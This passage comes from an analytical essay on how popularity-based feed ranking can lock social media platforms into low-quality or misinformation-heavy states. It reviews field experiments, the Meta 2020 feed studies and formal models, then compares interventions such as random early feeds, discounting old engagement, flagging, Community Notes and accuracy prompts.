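The promoted option was wrong in the first four rows and no better than its rival in the last two. It lost ground in every case, but its advantage wouldn't necessarily disappear. Judging by a straight line through the two results for the urn task, the share of wrong guesses would settle at about 34%. Halving the distance to that level would take about 20 times as many guesses, but each group had only 20 or 40 people.

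van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people recruited online. They answered seven questions, each with two options, such as two wallpapers, two songs or two film stars running for president. The better option was the one that most people chose when they saw no counts. In the main version, participants saw counts that gave the worse option an artificial lead of about 93% to 7%. Roughly half of the first 100 people chose it, but the better option eventually took the lead on all seven questions. Over the whole run, an average of 39% chose the worse option, compared with 37% of people who saw no counts.

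The result was different when popularity also determined which options people could choose. In this version, each new participant was linked to two random earlier choices. The participant could pick either option if the two differed, but if they were the same, the computer recorded that option automatically.

Let y be the worse option's share of past choices, and c the probability that someone with a free choice picks it. Both links lead to the worse option with probability y², and they lead to different options with probability 2y(1 − y). The drift of the worse option's share is therefore:

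y² + 2y(1 − y)c − y = y(1 − y)(2c − 1)

The worse option gains ground only if c is above 1/2. This was true for two of the seven questions, where c was 53.6% and 55.1%, and van de Rijt classed both as lock-in. With about 550 free choices per question, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so the evidence that c is above 1/2 is fairly good for the question at 55.1% but weak for the one at 53.6%.

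On the other five questions, c was between 35% and 43%, so the better option should eventually win. But if these rates stayed the same, the total number of choices would have to grow about 4,500-fold before the worse option lost its lead in the fastest case, and more than 300 million-fold in the slowest. If people became less likely to choose the worse option as its lead shrank, recovery would be faster. Even so, it could take a very long time to tell recovery from lock-in.

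Feeds are more like this second version, because users rarely see the items a feed leaves out. The main version is closer to a menu or a short list of search results. Van de Rijt similarly argues that lock-in on poor options comes mainly from limits on what people can try, not from a strong urge to copy others.

### Random head starts on real sites

Other researchers gave a small boost to randomly chosen items on live websites. Because the choice was random, boosted and unboosted items had the same quality on average, and later differences must come from the boost or from random variation.

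In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. According to MIT News, it covered 101,281 comments over five months. New comments received one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or neither. An artificial upvote increased the likelihood of positive ratings by 32% and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average.

Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect. According to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they attracted more real downvotes but also enough upvotes to cancel them out. Users corrected unfairly low scores but added to unfairly high ones. On a site like this, undeserved early success is probably a bigger problem than undeserved early failure, as long as people still see the comments that failed.

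Taylor's (2013) summary on his website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence in ratings. The result shows that one early vote can affect a comment's final score, but a higher average doesn't show that scores settle at separate high and low levels. A Pólya urn, which can settle at any level, would also produce a higher average. Voting on a comment probably slows once readers move on to newer discussions, so an inflated score may last because few people return to correct it.

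In 2014, a team including van de Rijt and Soong Moon Kang tested whether early success leads to further success in four settings. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they gave new projects zero, one or four donations. Projects given four then received 8.2 times as many further donations as those given none, but only 1.9 times as many as those given one. The difference between one and four was not statistically significant, and a similar number of projects in each group reached their funding goal.

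If later donations were proportional to earlier ones, four initial donations would have attracted four times as many as one. A ratio of 1.9 corresponds to a popularity effect (r) of roughly 0.5 in the trial-offer market. At that strength, an early lead shrinks relative to the total unless the platform also ranks projects by popularity. The effect was even weaker for product reviews on Epinions, where four initial positive ratings brought slightly fewer later ones than a single rating did.

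The university's announcement, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), also stressed that doubling the initial help did not double later success. Kang concluded that even small interventions can help people who start with very little.

How long the effect lasted depends on whether we measure the absolute gap or the ratio. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* describes the 2014 boosts as multiplying success rates by a factor that stayed mostly stable. The absolute gap can therefore keep growing while the ratio shrinks. For example, if a project with 4 donations gets 19 more and a project with 1 gets 10 more, the gap grows from 3 donations to 12, but the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.1.

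Small effects can also be hard to detect. In the 2014 study, adding 12 signatures to half of 200 petitions on Change.org had no significant effect on later signing. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues later posted 400 petitions that were more alike and varied the number of added signatures more widely. This time, the more signatures they added, the more people signed. Reinforcement therefore exists on that site too, but the result doesn't show that it is strong enough to cause lock-in.

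### Changing the feeds of real users

The studies described so far changed the popularity of individual items, but Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) changed whole feeds in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking.

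The results depend on the measure of content quality. Users with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. They also spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

The same project removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news.

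This doesn't settle whether resharing makes the mix of true and false news worse. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, that depends on whether users share true stories at a higher rate than false ones. If removing reshares cuts trustworthy and untrustworthy news by the same percentage, users see less of both but in the same proportion. Testing the model would require comparing the accuracy of reshared stories with that of original posts.

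In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced the amount of content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% in users' feeds on both platforms. This had no measurable effect on users' attitudes and beliefs, even among those who had previously seen a lot of this content. The average user had seen relatively little of it before the change, and a small group accounted for much of the exposure.

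Finding no effect on attitudes does not rule out a feedback loop. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, a worse feed changes what users share even though their preferences stay the same. To detect this, researchers would need to measure what users share after their feeds change and how accurate it is.

The chronological-feed experiment also had a timing problem. It ran from late September to late December 2020, and in early November Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims about the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which kept the algorithmic feed. Courthouse News reported their estimate that the changes cut views of misinformation by at least 24%.

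A 24% cut means Facebook's feed would otherwise have shown about 32% more misinformation. The randomized comparison is still valid for the ranking Facebook used at the time. But some of the chronological feed's disadvantage probably came from the emergency changes, so the result can't show how Facebook's ordinary ranking compares with a chronological feed.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, without changing what people saw during normal use. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets from each of 806 users' engagement-ranked feeds and the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets in a random order.

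The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. On one measure of quality, how much users said they wanted to see such tweets, the ranked feed was slightly better overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but worse for political tweets (by 0.18). None of these measures shows whether the tweets were accurate.

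Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked one. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. A platform that ranked by what users say they want could therefore show less anger and still give people a one-sided view of politics.

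In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rerank posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity in participants' X feeds in real time, without the company's help. The experiment ran for 10 days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. The reranking changed affective polarization, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own. This contrasts with the 2020 experiments, though the interventions differed. Hostility is also a different measure of quality from accuracy, and ten days is too short for posters to adapt to a new ranking rule.

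### Changing some feeds or the whole platform

All these feed experiments changed what some users saw while most of the platform stayed the same. They show how a new feed affects one person when everyone else's posts and shares are largely unaffected, but not where the platform would settle if everyone got the new feed, and the difference can be very large.

Suppose the platform in Danenberg and Fudenberg's main example has settled at its better steady state, where 58.9% of stories are true. Researchers then give 1% of users a feed that shows each copy of a false story 20% more often than each copy of a true one. True stories would make up 54.4% of what these users see, a fall of 4.5 percentage points. If everyone had this feed, the proportion of true stories on the platform would fall to 16.7%, as calculated earlier. That is a fall of 42.2 points, so the experiment would measure only about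 a tenth of the full effect.

Including more users in an experiment does not solve the problem if the treated and control groups share a platform. Suppose half the users get a feed that shows each copy of a false story 40% more often. A rough calculation suggests this would make the whole platform collapse. In the long run, 12.5% of the stories in the treated group's feeds would be true, compared with 16.7% in the control group's. The difference would be only about 4 percentage points because the control group's feeds would have collapsed too.

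The same problem affects comparisons with a chronological feed. As Milli and colleagues explain, engagement ranking can change what people post and whom they follow, which both affect the chronological feed. If creators have learned to write angry posts because the algorithm rewards them, those posts also appear when users sort by date. The audit would understate the algorithm's long-run effect on anger. Milli and colleagues also note that the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not capture changes in what people produce.

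Short experiments can also overstate the long-run change, because users may adapt to a worse feed by checking stories more carefully, as they do in Danenberg and Fudenberg's model while they are still sharing. A short experiment with a few users therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of changing the whole platform. Trials of accuracy prompts and warning labels have the same limitation when they randomize individual users.

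A better design would randomize whole communities, such as separate forums or groups, and give everyone in a community the same feed. Changes in sharing and posting could then affect what members see later. The communities would need to have little contact with one another, because members who belong to several would carry content across. Researchers would also need many communities, since the sample size would depend mainly on the number of communities, not users.

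### How to test for several stable states

The most direct test would be to start many copies of a platform with the same rules and content mix, and compare the levels of quality they settle at. If there are several stable states, these levels should form separate clusters. A continuous spread would look more like the results of a Pólya urn process.

Eight copies, as in the Music Lab, might not be enough to reveal the worse state. If each copy has a 20% chance of reaching it, there is about a 17% chance that all eight reach the better state instead. If each copy's chance is 10%, that figure rises to 43%.

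Starting size also matters because chance has less effect on a large platform. Large copies that start with the same mix could all reach the same state, and researchers might wrongly conclude that no other state existed. They could avoid this by starting some copies with mostly good content and others with mostly bad. If all copies later reach the same level, there is probably one stable state, at least between those starting points. van de Rijt's seven questions are a one-sided version of this test.

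Researchers could also temporarily change a ranking rule on a platform that has already settled. If quality stays at its new level long after the old rule is restored, the platform probably has more than one stable state. If quality returns to its earlier level, the change may have been too small to push the platform into another state.

Facebook's emergency changes in 2020 were a disturbance of this kind, because they were temporary and affected the whole platform. Researchers could compare misinformation before, during and well after the changes, but the results would be hard to interpret because the supply of false election stories also changed after the election.

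Experiments that randomize individual users can still measure the drift. Researchers could vary the proportion of true stories in different groups' feeds and record what each group shares. If views were independent, a few hundred views of true stories and as many of false ones at each proportion would be enough to detect the jump in discernment in Danenberg and Fudenberg's main example.

Researchers could combine these measurements with the supply of new stories and the reach of each share to estimate the drift at each level. If the estimated drift changed from positive to negative at two separate levels, the platform would probably have two stable states. This approach needs only short experiments, but it leaves out slower changes, such as creators adapting or users following different accounts. Researchers would still need to test its predictions on separate communities.

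One suggestive case from an existing platform is the pair of Reddit communities about COVID-19 mentioned in the first section, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2021. It has an advantage over the feed experiments because whole communities changed and their members could influence one another over time.

But there were only two communities, and their moderation differed, so each could have had only one possible long-run state. A stronger test would follow many pairs of similar communities under the same rules, or assign the stricter moderation at random. If communities under the same rules separated into clusters of high and low accuracy, and stayed there after small disturbances, that would be good evidence of several stable states. The YouTube view shares discussed earlier can't provide this evidence either, because they cover only one history of one group of channels.

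## What could move a platform out of a low-quality state?

Keeping a platform out of a low-quality state is much easier than moving it out. While a platform or a topic is young, changing the feed for about a thousand users can determine its long-run quality. Later, each new share changes the accumulated total very little, so an effective measure usually has to apply to everyone, by changing the ranking rule, the supply of false stories or the weight given to old engagement. Accuracy prompts and crowd-written notes can reduce the sharing of false content, but their measured effects are modest, and the trials followed individual users or posts rather than whole platforms.

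### Random feeds first, popular ones later

In Dasaratha and He's model, a high virality weight (λ) can make feeds more accurate, because popular stories reflect the judgement of many earlier users. Above a critical weight, however, the platform can also settle at a misleading steady state, in which most stories shown in feeds are wrong. Dasaratha and He avoid this state by having the platform fill early feeds at random (λ = 0), then switch to popularity (λ = 1) after a preset number of users.

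In one example, 55% of new stories are correct, each feed has seven stories, and each user shares three from whichever side has the majority. Quality here is viral accuracy, the share of popularity points that belong to correct stories. When feeds are based entirely on popularity (λ = 1), viral accuracy can settle at about 14.6% or 88.4%, with a repelling steady state at about 48% between them. With random feeds, the majority of the seven stories is correct about 61% of the time, which brings viral accuracy to about 59%. If the platform then switches to popularity, viral accuracy starts above 48% and tends to rise towards 88.4%.

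The random phase has to last long enough for early luck to average out. By a rough calculation, the platform still ends up in the misleading state about 20% of the time if the phase lasts 100 users, but less than 1% of the time if it lasts 1,000. In Dasaratha and He's simulations of similar platforms that used popularity from the start, viral accuracy was below one half in 28–36% of runs after 40,000 periods.

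Dasaratha and He prove that, with a suitable switching time, the probability of reaching the better state approaches 1 as the number of users grows. No fixed weight has a more accurate steady state than this one. A simpler rule, always using a weight just below the critical one, gets fairly close. In the example, the critical weight is about 0.76, and a platform that always used 0.75 would settle at a viral accuracy of about 85%. Its feeds would be only about 78% correct, because a quarter of the places would go to random stories.

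In practice, the platform would have to recognise when a new issue begins and keep popularity out of its ranking until enough independent stories have arrived. Early users would see less accurate feeds as a result. The method also depends on most new stories being correct. If one group floods the topic with false stories, the random phase gives those stories a lead. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's main example, the method would not help, because the feed is already random and five of every six new stories are false.

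Dasaratha and He suggest that regulators could limit viral content early in a discussion and relax the limit later. An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide which stories are true.

### Reducing the weight of old engagement

Suppose the platform in the example has settled at 14.6% after a million users. If it then switches to random feeds, viral accuracy must pass 48% before popularity ranking is safe again. This takes about three million more users, because their popularity points must outweigh the old ones.

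Discounting old engagement makes the change much faster. If the platform reduces the weight of all existing points by 0.1% with each new user, random feeds bring viral accuracy above 48% after about 1,400 users.

Discounting also makes a good state easier to disturb. A coordinated group could push a platform with a million users from 88.4% to below 48% by giving all its popularity points to false stories. This would take about 840,000 accounts in a row without discounting, but about 610 with it.

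A platform could instead reset every story's popularity score to 1. Viral accuracy would jump to 55%, the share of posted stories that are correct, and popularity ranking would then tend to raise it further. But the platform would need evidence that it was in the misleading state, which its share counts don't provide.

None of this raises quality in Danenberg and Fudenberg's main example once users have stopped sharing. New stories there are as likely to be false as the old ones, so forgetting the old ones leaves the share of true stories at 16.7%.

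### Cutting the supply of false stories

For such a platform, the supply of new stories matters most. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's main example, quality is the proportion of stories that are true, and the better state lasts until more than about eight false stories arrive for every true one. Just below that ratio, the platform can keep about 46% of its stories true, but just above it, users stop sharing and the proportion falls to about 11%.

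Because users withdraw, a small increase in false stories causes a large loss of quality. Danenberg and Fudenberg compare this to the "firehose of falsehood", a term for propaganda that overwhelms people with its volume.

Returning the inflow to its original level of five would not reverse the collapse. Users would start sharing very interesting stories again only if the inflow fell below about 2.6, and mildly interesting ones only if it fell below about 1.8. Preventing the inflow from rising above eight is much easier than reversing the collapse.

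Even stopping new false stories is not always enough. Danenberg and Fudenberg prove that false stories can persist as their inflow approaches zero if users share only very interesting stories when quality is at intermediate levels. Persistence also requires ρ(δθ − ½) to be greater than 1, where ρ is reach, δ is the chance that a false story seems very interesting and θ is its credibility, but meeting this condition doesn't guarantee persistence.

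If its reach is 40, the earlier example in which sharing made the platform worse can settle at about 13% true stories even when producers make almost no new false ones. An average period then adds about 3.6 true stories and 24 false ones, and nearly all of the false ones are copies of existing stories. Blocking the producers would not fix this platform unless the platform also removed copies or changed what users share.

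Danenberg and Fudenberg conclude that acting against the producers of false stories may work better than limiting the spread of existing ones. That seems right for prevention, but the examples suggest that a platform already in a bad state may need both.

### Changing how far each share travels

Greater reach improves quality when users share true stories at a higher rate than false ones (positive discernment). In the main example, doubling the reach from 40 to 80 raises the better state from 58.9% true to about 72%. It has no effect on the worse state, which stays at 16.7% true because nobody shares.

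It also makes a young platform more fragile. On the earlier platform with 100 stories, half of them true, one shared false story would then end sharing permanently, whereas with a reach of 40 it takes two shared in a row.

When discernment is negative, greater reach lowers quality. In the earlier example with three new false stories per period, doubling the reach from 20 to 40 moves the worse state from 13.7% true to about 9% true. More careful checking makes this decline smaller but does not reverse it.

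A cap on reach can therefore raise content quality on one platform and lower it on another. If each share can add at most 15 copies, the platform with negative discernment loses its worse state and always settles at about 37% true. But the main example loses its better state, which requires a reach of more than about 22, so it always settles at 16.7% true. A platform would need to measure discernment before choosing a cap.

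Ravazzi and colleagues study another kind of limit, which moves exposure from channels with more than an equal share of engagement to those with less. In a simulation with 500 users and five channels, all five stayed near 20% with this limit, whereas one eventually dominated without it.

The control was fairly mild. A channel with all the engagement would still have received 88% of the exposure that depends on popularity, and each of the other four would have received 3%. This is the same as splitting 15% of that exposure equally among all five channels. Ravazzi and colleagues show that such guaranteed exposure prevents permanent lock-in even when users ignore quality, and that increasing it shortens each monopoly.

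But spreading attention more evenly doesn't necessarily improve content. Quality had no influence in the simulation, so the results show only that the control can prevent a monopoly. If the leading channel were also the best, the same control would move some attention to worse channels.

### Flagging some of the false stories

Flagging false stories stops some users from sharing them, but it can also make people trust unflagged stories more. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, θ can represent the fraction of false stories that the platform does not flag. Users share a false story only if it has no flag and they don't notice that it is false. When the platform flags more, users pay less attention to the unflagged stories.

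Suppose users would catch 80% of false stories if the platform flagged none. Holding the mix of stories fixed, their attention is proportional to θ, which gives:

| False stories flagged | Unflagged false stories that users catch | Chance of sharing a false story once drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 72% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 75% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% | 9% |

Here the platform has to flag more than three-quarters of false stories to do better than flagging none. More generally, as long as users keep the same sharing rule, flagging slightly more does harm only if users already catch over half of the unflagged false stories by checking. In the main example users catch less than a fifth, so flagging helps. Raising the flagging rate from 10% to 20% would increase the share of true stories in the better state from 58.9% to about 64%.

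The result is different when a platform has settled at the point where users are indifferent between sharing very interesting stories and not sharing them. More flagging makes sharing safer, so users remain willing to share even when a smaller proportion of stories are true. More flagging therefore lowers the long-run proportion of true stories.

Experimental evidence supports part of this mechanism. Danenberg and Fudenberg cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues of the "implied truth effect", in which people treat stories without a warning as if someone had checked them. That study concerned people's judgements of individual stories, so it doesn't show that warnings make a whole platform worse. In the model, flagging is less likely to do harm when users check little before sharing, as real users seem to do.

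### What crowd-written notes change

X's Community Notes system lets users write notes on misleading posts. It displays a note only if enough raters with different views find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from 2023 with a proposed note. It compared the 6,757 posts that displayed a note with weighted averages of similar posts that did not.

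After a note appeared, a post received 46% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6% and 5.5%, which implies that about three-quarters of reposts would normally have happened before the note appeared. Notes that appeared sooner had larger effects, which is consistent with the importance of early action in the models.

Notes on some posts might make users trust posts without notes more, which is called the implied truth effect. If this effect is strong, the comparison could slightly overstate the benefit of notes, because users would also trust the posts in the comparison group more. The study measures the effect on posts with notes, not on the accuracy of everything users share.

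Other results are less consistent. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one analysis in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), notes make authors more likely to delete misleading posts, but they can also draw attention to those posts. According to the same review, X and Meta don't automatically reduce a post's visibility when it receives a note.

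Notes also seem to have little effect on the users whose posts they correct. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that users did not lose followers after receiving notes, so their later posts could still reach the same audience. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared users whose posts displayed notes with users whose posts had notes proposed but never shown, using posts from October 2022 to June 2024. It found no detectable reduction in later misleading posts.

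In terms of Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, notes reduce the spread of some false stories but probably have little effect on the supply of new ones. They could raise quality on a platform where people are still sharing, but would do little for one where sharing has collapsed because most new posts are false.

### How strong a nudge has to be

Platforms can also try to change how people decide what to share. Dasaratha and He calculate how large one such nudge must be. In their model, users gain u for sharing a correct story, and the nudge gives them an extra v for sharing a story that agrees with their own information.

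Take a feed of six stories, with four on one side and two on the other, and a user whose own story supports the minority. If all the stories are equally reliable, the evidence is four against three, so the majority is correct with probability q, the accuracy of a single story. Sharing a majority story earns qu on average, while sharing one that matches the user's own information earns (1 − q)u + v. The nudge can change the user's choice only if:

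v ≥ (2q − 1)u

When the virality weight is above its critical level, every equilibrium on a large platform has a misleading steady state if v is below a minimum value. This minimum is 0.1u at q = 0.55 and 0.4u at q = 0.7, where u is the value of a correct share. It applies to feeds with an even number of stories, and reaching it does not guarantee that the misleading state disappears.

A different kind of nudge, a reminder to care about accuracy, would raise u rather than v in this model. Users already share what they think is most likely to be correct, so a higher u would change nothing. In Danenberg and Fudenberg's model, though, reminders could help by making users check more.

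### Trials of accuracy prompts

There is some evidence that users need such reminders. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. They estimated that inattention explained 51% of the willingness to share false headlines, mistaken belief 33%, and a preference for sharing headlines despite knowing they were false 16%.

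Researchers messaged 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, asking each to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. They measured quality using fact-checkers' ratings of the news sites that users linked to, and did not measure whether individual stories were true. In the 24 hours after the message, average quality rose by 4.8% on days when users would have tweeted, or 2.1% when the calculation included days without tweets.

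Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments, which had 26,863 participants in total. Accuracy prompts reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 10% and had no significant effect on true ones. Discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines, rose by 72%, but it started very low, so the increase was only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

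An independent replication found a weaker effect. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) found no significant improvement among their first 701 participants. After they added 882 more, the combined data showed a small improvement. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also describes the overall effect as small. It notes that in a 16-country study, prompts did not help in countries where people were more likely to believe misinformation.

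The largest trial, reported by Lin, Pennycook and colleagues (2024) in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, covered 33 million Facebook users. Some of them saw advertisements containing accuracy prompts, an average of 3.2 over three weeks. Among people who had recently shared misinformation, the first prompt reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks. In a separate Twitter trial, people saw about three prompts a day for at least eight days, and active users who had previously shared misinformation became 3.7–6.3% less likely to share low-quality content.

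These effects would move a platform only slightly in Danenberg and Fudenberg's main example. If everyone became permanently 2.6% less likely to share a false story they had drawn, and stayed just as likely to share a true one, the share of true stories in the better state would rise from 58.9% to about 60.5%. A 10% reduction would raise it to about 65%. Neither reduction would help after a collapse, because there would be no sharing left to improve.

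Pennycook and colleagues argue that the total effect could be larger, because a user who shares better content improves what their followers see and share. The researchers' simulations support this, but the trials did not measure those later effects.

### Who would have to act

The measures also serve different kinds of quality, and only some are available to people outside the platform.

| Measure | What it could improve | Who could apply it |
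|---|---|---|
| Random feeds first | Viral accuracy | The platform, or a regulator through a general rule |
| Discounting or resetting popularity | Viral accuracy | The platform |
| Fewer new false stories | Share of stories that are true | The platform and others able to deter producers |
| Limits on reach | Share of stories that are true, if users have negative discernment | The platform |
| Guaranteed exposure | Spread of attention across channels | The platform |
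| Flags and notes | Accuracy of the posts that people share | Fact-checkers or volunteers, with the platform's help |
| Accuracy prompts | Accuracy of posts or reliability of the sites people link to | The platform, or anyone who can buy advertisements |

None of these measures directly rewards creators for working harder. A platform could do that by, for example, withholding recommendations from creators whose work falls below a standard.

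The platform's owner controls most of the options but may not want to use them. Random early feeds could lower engagement, and limits on popular channels could upset the creators who attract the largest audiences. Accuracy prompts are easier for a platform to accept, since in the Facebook trial they had no significant effect on how many other posts people shared. An academic team ran the Twitter trial by buying advertisements, so outsiders can use prompts even if a platform won't change its feed.
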